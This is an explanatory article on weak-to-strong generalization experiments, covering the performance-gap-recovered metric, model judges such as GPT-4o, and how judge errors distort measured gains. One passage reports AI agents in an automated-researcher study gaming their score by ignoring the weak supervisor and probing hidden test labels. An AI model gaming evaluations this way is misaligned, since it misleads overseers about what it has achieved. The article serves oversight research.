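# Using stronger models as the gold judge in open-ended weak-to-strong experiments

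## Weak-to-strong experiments and how their results are measured

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model (the strong student) on labels, preferences or example answers from a less capable one (the weak supervisor), then measure how much of its ability the student retains. This is easy to measure when every test question has a known answer. Open-ended tasks, such as writing advice or explaining a legal problem at length, have many acceptable answers and no answer key to show which is best. Many studies of these tasks therefore rely on a gold judge, another model, usually a stronger one, whose verdicts researchers treat as the standard of quality. The improvement a study reports then depends on the judge as well as the student.

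### Why a small model stands in for a person

Weak-to-strong experiments grew out of a worry that people will be unable to supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers would not be able to tell reliably whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run.

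No superhuman assistant existed in 2023 to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that announced the paper, presents this as a simple analogy that researchers can test today. The setup needs no human participants and works with any pair of models that differ in ability. Unlike in the real situation, the researchers also know the right answers, even where the weak supervisor gets them wrong.

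A student that fitted its training data perfectly would copy its supervisor's mistakes. It could do better than its supervisor if its initial training on vast amounts of text has already taught it most of what the task requires, so that the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues noted that results from these experiments may be better than humans would get when supervising superhuman models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, and so at copying human errors, whereas current large models are not especially good at imitating small ones. The large models in the experiment had also already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make that level of skill easier to bring out than superhuman skill.

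### Three models and one fraction

The standard design has three arms. Each involves fine-tuning, which means training a model further, after its initial training, on examples of a particular task.

1. **Weak supervisor.** Researchers fine-tune a small model on the correct labels for half of the training data. They then have it label the other half, errors included.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels and never show it the correct ones.
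3. **Ceiling.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels, to see what it can do with the best supervision available.

All three then face the same held-out test, and the researchers compute the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 40%, the student 50% and the ceiling 70%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is one third. PGR is 0 when the student scores the same as its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

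*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. It measured accuracy as how often each model's scores agreed with existing preference labels on pairs of answers. In one setting the weak supervisor reached 74.03%, the student 75.74% and the ceiling 79.34%, which gives a PGR of about 32%. That is almost the same as in the invented example, but from a gain of 1.71 points instead of 10. The 32% is a rough estimate, because the weak and student accuracies had standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.72 points across three training runs.

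PGR can be misleading when its denominator is small. In another of Le and colleagues' settings, the student beat its supervisor by 0.82 points, but the PGR was roughly 1,000% because the ceiling scored less than a tenth of a point above the weak supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the original experiment with openly available models, excluded four of its 25 datasets from its results because all three arms had near-perfect scores. If the weak supervisor outscores the ceiling, the denominator is negative, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case.

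The numerator can also be negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

The ceiling is one model trained in one way on the best supervision the researchers had, so a student can score above it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a student that learned from a weak model's attempts at ScienceWorld, an interactive task, scored higher than a ceiling model trained on expert demonstrations. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three raw scores.

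### The 2023 results and their answer keys

Burns and colleagues ran the design in December 2023 on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used three groups of tasks, all with existing labels.

| Task | What decided correctness | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | The dataset's own labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
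| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps between the models |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | A person's choice between two answers | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% |

The result that drew the most attention came from a modified training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this objective raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI said that GPT-4, trained this way under a GPT-2-level supervisor, performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

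That failure matters for open-ended tasks because the preference data was the closest the paper came to testing long answers. Even there, the student only had to pick the better of two finished answers, not write one.

Burns and colleagues also found that the result depends on the kind of errors in the weak labels, not only on how many there are. They built several sets of labels with identical error rates but different kinds of error, and PGR varied widely between them. When the errors were random, the student could average them out and perform much better than its supervisor. When the researchers put the weak label in the prompt, which made it trivial to copy, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

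Later work has mostly continued to score models against answer keys. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses science quizzes, reading comprehension and school mathematics. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a more recent study, also uses labels. In it, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 invent their own training methods. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training systems.

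Wen and colleagues used three test sets, each requiring a choice between two labels, and picked the problem because a program could score it. The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually correct. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify these entries because they had a clear idea of what a correct answer was and how a model should arrive at it.

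### What changes when the output is a long answer

Burns and colleagues left "complicated generative tasks" to future work. In May 2026, Le and colleagues still listed broader evaluation on open-ended generation as work they had not done. By then, other studies had included tasks with long outputs, generally graded by a model.

PGR can still be computed when models generate text, as long as the text can be scored against a reference answer. The chess puzzles already required the model to write out a move. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models fill in slots, such as the name of a restaurant, from requests to a home assistant. The models generated the text freely, but each request had a reference answer, and the scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses. With plain fine-tuning, a single weak supervisor gave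 a PGR of at most 0.399. Combining five weak supervisors gave 0.668, and a further round of training on the weak models' preferences raised the average to 0.705.

Now suppose the task is a page of advice for a tenant whose landlord will not return a deposit. Two good pages may share hardly a sentence, so matching against a reference no longer works. The weak supervisor can't simply attach a label either. It has to write a page of its own or choose between two pages, and these kinds of supervision feed different kinds of training:

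- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example answers, or demonstrations, piece by piece. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the stage that teaches format and basic instruction-following.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on the pairs and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

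Cui and colleagues first trained the student on the weak models' demonstrations. They then had the weak models rank several of the student's outputs and trained the student on the best and worst of each batch.

The ceiling also becomes harder to build. A classification task needs only the dataset's labels, but the tenant's page needs demonstrations or preferences that are clearly better than the weak supervisor's, and these have to come from skilled people or a stronger model. If they are mediocre, the ceiling will be too low and PGR too high. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 60% instead of 70% would raise PGR from one third to one half without any improvement in the student.

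The test itself also requires someone to decide which page is better. EleutherAI concluded from its mixed results that even a model that happens to generalise well needs checking, and that the check requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Labelled tasks have an answer key for this, but open-ended tasks have to rely on the gold judge, and any errors it makes affect every term of the PGR formula.

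A dataset's labels can also come from a model. UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets that Le and colleagues used, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. Ordinary-looking accuracy on this dataset therefore measures agreement with GPT-4.

### Scores and win rates

Studies of long outputs mostly report one of two numbers.

One is an average score. A gold reward model reads each prompt and answer and returns a single number, and the study averages these over the test prompts. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

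P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding five to every score wouldn't change these percentages. A rise in average score from 1.2 to 1.5 therefore has meaning only relative to the reward model that produced it. PGR removes part of this problem, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the fraction unchanged, but it still depends on how the reward model spaces its scores. If one reward model scores every weak answer 0, every student answer 1 and every ceiling answer 3, and another scores them 0, 1 and 2, the two rank every pair of answers identically, but the PGR is one third under the first and one half under the second.

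A reward model can be either the student or the judge in weak-to-strong experiments. In Le and colleagues' experiments, it is the student and is graded against existing preference labels. In an open-ended experiment, a gold reward model grades the student.

The other common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. *G-Zero* (2026) shows the usual arrangement, although it is a study of models that train on data they generate themselves, not a weak-to-strong experiment. It uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for general conversational quality. GPT-4-Turbo provides the comparison answers, a large Qwen3 model is the judge, and the reported win rate is adjusted for answer length.

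A study can compute PGR from the win rates of all three arms. If the 40%, 50% and 70% in the worked example were win rates instead of accuracies, PGR would still be one third. But an accuracy of 50% means that half the answers matched a key, while a win rate of 50% means that the judge chose half of them over a particular set of comparison answers, so changing that set changes all three win rates. If the comparison answers are poor enough, every arm wins nearly always, the gap between weak supervisor and ceiling shrinks towards zero, and PGR becomes as unstable as it was in Le and colleagues' 1,000% case.

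Some experiments compare the student's answers directly with those of its weak supervisor. A win rate of 50% then means no gain over the supervisor, and 60% means the judge preferred the student's answer on three out of five prompts. Without a ceiling in the comparison, the win rate doesn't measure how much of the strong model's ability the weak supervision failed to bring out.

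## What published studies used as the gold judge

A model is a gold judge because of how a study uses it, so it need not be the most capable model in the experiment. The label is also no evidence that the model judges well. The usual choice has been a member of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, often grading students with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). But *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model of 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of its weak supervisors, to grade a student of 70 billion. A smaller judge can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

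### Three forms of judge

Gold judges come in three forms, and each produces a different kind of number.

- **Comparison.** Researchers prompt a general-purpose model with a request and two answers, and it picks one. The result is a win rate.
- **Marks.** Researchers prompt the model to give each answer a mark, often from 1 to 10. MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, works this way and needs no comparison answer.
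- **Gold reward model.** A reward model scores each answer on its own. It receives no instructions about what to look for, so its idea of quality comes entirely from its training.

The wording of the prompt matters in the first two forms. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt told their judge to choose its "preferred output, which can be subjective" in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025). In their helpfulness prompt, Lyu and colleagues asked for one overall mark covering accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, among other things. In both cases the judge stands in for human preference, so an accurate answer can lose to a less accurate one that is fuller or friendlier, even when the judge follows its instructions.

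At other times the judge has to measure correctness as well as taste. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (ICML 2026) includes sample prompts of both kinds. One is "Who wears short shorts?", where the better reply is a matter of taste. The other is about what Kevlar is made of. The student got one of the two chemical ingredients wrong before weak-to-strong training and corrected it afterwards. A judge can reward that improvement for the right reason only if it knows the chemistry. A win rate counts both kinds of prompt equally, so it mixes taste and correctness in proportions that depend on the test set.

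### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard produce a win rate

Two benchmarks supply many of the open-ended results in this literature. Both follow the same steps.

1. **Prompts.** AlpacaEval 2 has 805, covering open questions, reasoning, creative writing and everyday instructions. Arena-Hard has 500 more difficult ones, drawn from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.
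2. **Comparison answers.** One fixed model answers every prompt. For AlpacaEval 2 this is GPT-4 Turbo, in its preview version of November 2023 (GPT-4-1106-preview). For Arena-Hard it is the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314).
3. **Answers to grade.** The model under test answers the same prompts.
4. **Verdicts.** The judge reads each prompt with both answers and picks the better one.
5. **Win rate.** The verdicts give a raw win rate. AlpacaEval 2 adds a length-controlled version, which adjusts for judges' liking for longer answers, and Arena-Hard has a style-controlled version, which also adjusts for features such as formatting.

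Researchers usually keep a benchmark's prompts and comparison answers but choose their own judge. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* used GPT-4-1106-preview for both benchmarks, so on AlpacaEval 2 the judge compared the student's answers with its own. Another study used GPT-4o-mini, and *G-Zero* used a Qwen3 model. Because the judges differ, the studies' AlpacaEval 2 scores are not on the same scale.

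Studies also differ in how they turn verdicts into a win rate. Ye and colleagues averaged the probability that the judge assigned to choosing the tested model's answer, instead of counting how often the judge chose it. If the judge gave that answer a 60% chance on every prompt, averaging would produce a win rate of 60%, while counting the more likely choice would produce 100%.

### Exact match, code execution and GPT-4o in one study

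Ye and colleagues, unusually, used the same methods on tasks with and without an answer key. They wanted to know how best to use a weak supervisor's judgements. They first trained student models on demonstrations written by a smaller model, the weak supervisor. This supervisor then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used the comparisons either for DPO, the standard preference training method, or for their own method, iterative label refinement (ILR), which repairs the training data. In ILR, the supervisor compares each demonstration with an alternative written by a student model, the version it judges better goes into the dataset, and a new student trains on the result. Each round changes at most 15% of the demonstrations.

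| Task | Supervisor and student sizes, in billions of parameters | What decided quality |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2 and 7; 7 and 70 | Exact match with the correct final number |
| Database queries in SQL (BIRD) | 2 and 70 | Running the query on the database |
| Following instructions safely (SaferPaca) | 2 and 7 | GPT-4o's preference between the student's answer and a reference answer |

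The ordering was the same under all three graders. Students beat the supervisors whose demonstrations they had learned from, but fell well short of the same models trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then helped little or not at all and sometimes made results worse, while ILR brought further improvement. With the smaller pair on mathematics, accuracy under DPO fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. Under ILR it rose from 36.5% to 38.5% by the third round, then fell to 37.9%.

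The agreement is valuable because two of these graders don't rely on a model's ratings. If ILR had won only under GPT-4o, it might just have been producing prose GPT-4o rates highly. But each grader was used on a different task, so the agreement can't show that GPT-4o chose the better answer on any particular prompt, or that it got the size of the gain right. The SaferPaca test is also fairly narrow, because 278 of its 578 questions are safety questions whose reference answer is a stock one-line refusal. On those questions, the win rate measures how a response compares with that refusal.

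In another experiment, Ye and colleagues used paid workers as the weak supervisors instead of a small model. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. GPT-4o was still the gold judge, and ILR again did better than DPO.

### A cheaper judge and a second opinion

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called WSPO. They measure how much preference training raised or lowered the probability that a small, weak model gives each answer, then train the large student model to make corresponding changes instead of copying the weak model's answers. The idea is that the weak model's answers reflect its limitations, while the change in its behaviour mostly reflects what preference training taught it.

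The first experiment in the WSPO paper needed no judge, because the task was to write summaries of 20 to 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a program checked the length. The paper calls the share of summaries within these limits a "win rate" too, although no summaries are compared with each other. By this measure, WSPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning applied directly to the large model.

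For open-ended chat, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, as the judge, partly to save money. They then repeated the Arena-Hard grading with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from September 2024. In these results, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters supervised the student, Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

| Student | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | MT-Bench mark |
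|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.73% | 28.32% | 39.70% | 34.40% | 7.19 |
| DPO on preference data | 32.10% | 28.15% | 39.30% | 34.00% | 7.26 |
| WSPO | 47.04% | 48.32% | 49.60% | 45.20% | 7.33 |

WSPO ranks first in every column. The second judge's scores were four or five points lower, but the gain on Arena-Hard was similar, at 10.8 points compared with 9.9 under the first judge. The second judge is not a fully independent check because it belongs to the same family as the models it graded.

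The smaller differences are less stable. DPO raised the student's length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench score but slightly lowered its results in the other three columns. The size of WSPO's gain also varied by benchmark. It was 9.9 percentage points on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o-mini compared answers, but 0.14 points on MT-Bench, where the same model marked them out of 10. The prompts differ too, so the form of judging doesn't account for all of the gap, but a reader who saw only one of these numbers could think the effect was large or trivial, depending on which one it was.

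### A reward model, GPT-4o and human raters on the same task

Lyu and colleagues used all three kinds of grader that an open-ended study could reasonably use. Their method, MACPO, trains the supervisor and student together over several rounds. Each learns from the other's good answers and learns to avoid its own bad ones. The student was Llama 2 70B, the three supervisors had 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and the tests covered helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation.

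The gold reward model gave MACPO an average of 67.85 out of 100 across three test sets, against 49.41 for plain fine-tuning on the weak supervisors' answers. The researchers used an S-shaped function to convert each raw reward score to this 0–100 scale, which changes the spacing between scores and so can change PGR. For example, raw scores of 0, 1 and 3 for supervisor, student and ceiling give a PGR of 33%, but the converted scores of about 50, 73 and 95 give 51%.

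GPT-4o and human raters then compared MACPO with the strongest competing methods on 100 prompts from each test set. GPT-4o read each pair of answers in both orders and marked each answer out of 10. The researchers converted these marks into wins, ties and losses. The human raters, who had undergraduate degrees, chose between the answers directly. The table shows MACPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, averaged over the three test sets.

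| MACPO compared with | GPT-4o | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD, which trains on answers written under good and bad instructions | +52.33 | +54.67 |
| Self-rewarding, in which the student marks its own answers | +51.00 | +52.00 |
| Burns and colleagues' confidence method, adapted for text | +76.67 | +77.33 |

GPT-4o's averages are very close to the human raters', but the two differ more on individual test sets. MACPO's lead over RLCD on the harmlessness test was 44 points according to GPT-4o and 27 according to human raters. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second safety dataset, it was 59 and 75 respectively. These two differences nearly cancel in the average. Some of the disagreement is chance, since each test had only 100 prompts. GPT-4o and the human raters always agreed on which method was ahead, but that is fairly easy when the leads are this large.

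### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

ConG, the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, also uses two versions of a weak model, from before and after preference training. It combines them to generate new answers, favouring at each step words that the training made more probable, as long as the trained version gives those words a reasonably high probability. The student first learns to reproduce these answers, then goes through DPO with the weak models' answer as the preferred one and its own as the rejected one.

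In the main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GPT-4-1106-preview judged every answer. All figures below are win rates in percent, and each average covers the four measures.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Qwen average | Llama average |
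|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor after DPO | 29.4 | 34.9 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Student before training | 32.3 | 30.2 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from the weak model before DPO | 17.8 | 17.2 | 27.4 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from the weak model after DPO | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Confidence method | 21.2 | 20.7 | 27.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
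| WSPO, altered | 18.6 | 21.0 | 29.1 | 33.7 | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| WeakTeacher | 36.8 | 38.7 | 46.5 | 52.0 | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG, first stage only | 38.7 | 43.1 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG | 43.0 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The first four number columns are for Qwen. The paper gives an average of 29.6 for the Llama supervisor, but the supervisor's four scores average 31.3.

ConG won on every measure for both families, and the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 and human raters graded them. WSPO scored low in these experiments, whereas Zhu and colleagues' student improved by almost ten points on Arena-Hard, but the two papers used different student models, judges and versions of WSPO. The original version learns from answers in an outside dataset. The ConG experiments replaced these with answers from the weak model so that no method had outside help, and the ConG paper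 acknowledges that this lowers WSPO's performance.

The smaller Qwen supervisor outscored the larger student, 37.8 to 35.2, before weak-to-strong training. The supervisor had been through DPO for this kind of task and the student had not. The paper measures gains from the student's starting score, which gives ConG 17.5 points. Measured from the supervisor's score, as in the numerator of PGR, the gain is 14.9. Plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers raised the student's score by 0.7 points but left it 1.9 points below the supervisor, so the choice of baseline determines whether that result is a gain or a loss.

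Scores on tests with answer keys barely changed. After ConG, the Qwen student's accuracy went from 71.80% to 71.42% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 80.44% to 80.21% on GSM8K. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the training did no damage. The small changes also suggest that the 17.5-point gain came mostly from how the student answers requests, and that any gain in knowledge or mathematical skill was too small for these tests to detect.

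### Gains without a ceiling

Weak-to-strong studies routinely report results for all three arms when the dataset has an answer key. In one experiment on science questions in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor scored 64.70%, the student 83.30% and the ceiling 93.40%, so the student recovered 65% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The open-ended studies report less of the information needed for this calculation.

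| Study | Judge of open-ended answers | Ceiling for those answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes, the same strong model trained on reference demonstrations | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, with Qwen2.5-72B as a check | Only a loose equivalent, the strong model trained with DPO | Not reported |
| Lyu and colleagues | A gold reward model, GPT-4o and human raters | None in the main results | Cannot be computed |
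| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | GPT-4-1106-preview, with GPT-5 and human raters as checks | None in the main results | Cannot be computed |

In the ConG experiments, the researchers trained the two weak models with DPO and two similar methods on preference pairs scored by a separate reward model. The main table has no results for the same training on the two strong models, which would have shown what they could do with better supervision than the weak model's answers. Without that comparison, the Qwen student's 52.7 could be most of what it was capable of or only a small part of it.

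Even when a study has a candidate for the ceiling, PGR isn't always informative. In the WSPO experiments, the obvious candidate is the 7-billion-parameter student trained directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the supervisor scored 4.00%, this candidate 39.30% and the WSPO student 49.60%, which would make PGR 129%. But the student had scored 39.70% before any of this training, so a model that had learned nothing from its supervisor would get a PGR of 101%. The student was an instruction-tuned model that its developer had already trained extensively, and the extra DPO did not improve its score on this benchmark. Almost the entire gap between the supervisor and the candidate ceiling was there from the start, so we could learn very little about weak supervision from this PGR.

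### Judges and answer keys in 2026

The main ConG results were published at ICML in 2026 but rely on a judge model from November 2023. This makes them easier to compare with older results, but the judge is several generations behind current models.

Other weak-to-strong work from the same year did not need a judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and Wen and colleagues both relied on labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) let their models write long solutions but graded them on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition where every question has a definite answer.

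This last study matters for the open-ended results because its method resembles WSPO. Feng and colleagues also compare a small model before and after training, and use the change in its probabilities to train a larger one. They trained the small model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It scored 51.3% on the 2024 competition, below the 56.7% that one of the larger models scored on its own. Training that larger model to match the small one directly lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the change in probabilities raised its score to 63.1%.

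Results from competition mathematics show that a student can learn something useful from the change in a weaker model, and these results don't depend on a judge's preferences. But they can't confirm the size of the gains in conversation, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-1106-preview were the judges.

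## How a judge's errors change the measured gain

Every judge gets some verdicts wrong. If it errs at the same rates on answers from the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, the raw gain shrinks but PGR stays the same. If it is more lenient or harsher towards one model's answers, the measured gain can grow, vanish or change sign. Testing on more prompts doesn't remove this bias.

### Equal errors

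In the simplest case, the judge marks each answer right or wrong. Three numbers then determine a model's score:

- **a**, the model's true accuracy, is the share of its answers that really are correct.
- **t**, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- **f**, the false-positive rate, is the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts.

The judge accepts t × a correct answers and f × (1 − a) incorrect ones, which add up to:

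judged score = f + (t − f)a

If a judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and the true scores are 40%, 50% and 70% as in the worked example, the weak supervisor's judged score is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 48%. The student's is 55% and the ceiling's is 69%. The judge overstates the scores of the two weaker models and slightly understates the score of the strongest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel out, f / (f + 1 − t), which is two thirds here. Below that accuracy, the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects.

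The student's true gain of 10 points has become 7, and the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling has become 21. Subtracting one judged score from another removes the f at the front and leaves t − f times the true difference. Both differences therefore shrink by the same factor, 0.7, which cancels in the fraction:

judged PGR = (t − f)(student − weak) / (t − f)(ceiling − weak) = true PGR

So PGR is 7/21, still one third. The factor t − f, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It cancels out of PGR for any value except 0, including negative ones. A judge that accepted wrong answers more often than right ones would rank the three models in reverse order and still produce a PGR of one third.

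This depends on the judge having only two marks to give. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a better-than-chance judge with the same error rates for every model will rank the models correctly if it marks answers right or wrong, but not necessarily if it uses three or more marks. Suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3, and the judge's only mistake is to give a 3 to 80% of the answers that deserve a 2. A model whose answers all deserve a 2 then averages 2.8 instead of 2. It ranks above a better model whose answers deserve a 1 40% of the time and a 3 60% of the time, because that model gets the 2.2 average it deserves. The same can happen with marks out of 10.

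### Errors that differ between models

Differential error means that t or f differs between the models being compared. For instance, the student may have picked up a style that the judge favors, or it may descend from the same model as the judge. The table shows how the worked example changes when one rate changes for one model and the other rates stay at t = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

| Judge's errors | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
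|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true scores) | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.33 |
| Equal for all three models | 48% | 55% | 69% | 0.33 |
| f = 0.3 for the student | 48% | 60% | 69% | 0.57 |
| t = 0.8 for the ceiling | 48% | 55% | 62% | 0.50 |
| f = 0.3 for the student and t = 0.8 for the ceiling | 48% | 60% | 62% | 0.86 |
| f = 0.3 for the weak supervisor | 54% | 55% | 69% | 0.07 |

None of these changes is large, but the measured PGR ranges from 0.07 to 0.86 for a student that actually recovered one third of the gap. If the judge marks some of the ceiling model's correct answers wrong, PGR rises even though the student's score stays the same.

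A judge can produce differential error without favouring any model. Its t and f are averages over prompts. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that a single pair of rates hides differences between easy and hard cases. If the student's extra correct answers are mostly on hard prompts, where the judge often fails to recognise correct answers, the student's t will be lower than its supervisor's.

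The judge's overall rate of agreement with people doesn't show any of this. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the judge is right about 85% of the student's answers and scores the student at 55%. A judge that made only lenient mistakes (t = 1, f = 0.3) would also be right 85% of the time but would give 65%. One that made only harsh mistakes (t = 0.7, f = 0) would give 35%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that a judge that agrees with the truth at rate r can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Most judges will do better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much better.

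### When a student appears to improve but hasn't

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the judged difference between two versions of a system into a part that reflects real improvement and a part that doesn't. For a student and its weak supervisor:

judged gain = (t − f) × true gain + (change in t) × a + (change in f) × (1 − a)

Here t − f is the supervisor's value, a is the student's true accuracy, and each change is the student's rate minus the supervisor's. If the true gain is zero, the first term is zero, and the student appears to improve whenever the other two terms have a positive sum.

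Suppose the student and its supervisor are both 40% accurate, but the judge's f is 0.3 for the student and 0.2 for the supervisor. The judge then scores the student at 54% and the supervisor at 48%. With the ceiling at 69%, PGR is 0.29, which is hard to distinguish from the one third that a real 10-point gain would produce. Even if the student's true accuracy fell to just above 30%, the judge would still score it higher than its supervisor.

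Li found a similar case among coding agents, which write patches (code changes) to fix reported bugs. The success rate measured by automated tests changed by −0.4 points from one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its successor, with a 95% interval of −5.2 to 4.4. When GPT-5 mini judged the same patches, the measured improvement was 8.0 points, and with GPT-6 Sol as the judge it was 9.6.

A ranking reverses when the differential terms are larger than (t − f) times the true gain and opposite to it in sign, so small true differences are the most easily reversed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong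 ones when Gemma had written them. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the same judges put Gemma about 4 points behind.

### How judges treat stronger models

Weak-to-strong experiments compare models of different ability by design, so it matters if the judge's error rate varies with the ability of the model being judged. Li measured this with 35 coding agents, all running on the same basic software. Three judges assessed each patch without seeing the test results. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on which agent wrote them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%. On the same tasks, the judges were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed patch from the more capable half of the agents than from the less capable half.

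The tests are not perfect either. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and its review contradicted the test result for 23% of them. The rate was about the same for weak and strong agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

A judge like this would tend to overstate a student's raw gain, because the student is more capable than its supervisor. It would probably be lenient towards the ceiling model too, which makes the effect on PGR harder to predict. If f were 0.2 for the weak supervisor, 0.3 for the student and 0.4 for the ceiling, with t at 0.9 throughout, the scores in the worked example would be 48%, 60% and 75%, giving a PGR of 0.44. That is too high, but closer to the true value than the 0.57 that results when the judge is lenient only to the student.

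The two kinds of error can also partly cancel. Li had each of the three judges compare 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions. On average, differential error added 6.8 points to the newer version's lead and ordinary shrinkage removed about 4, so the measured lead was 2.8 points too large.

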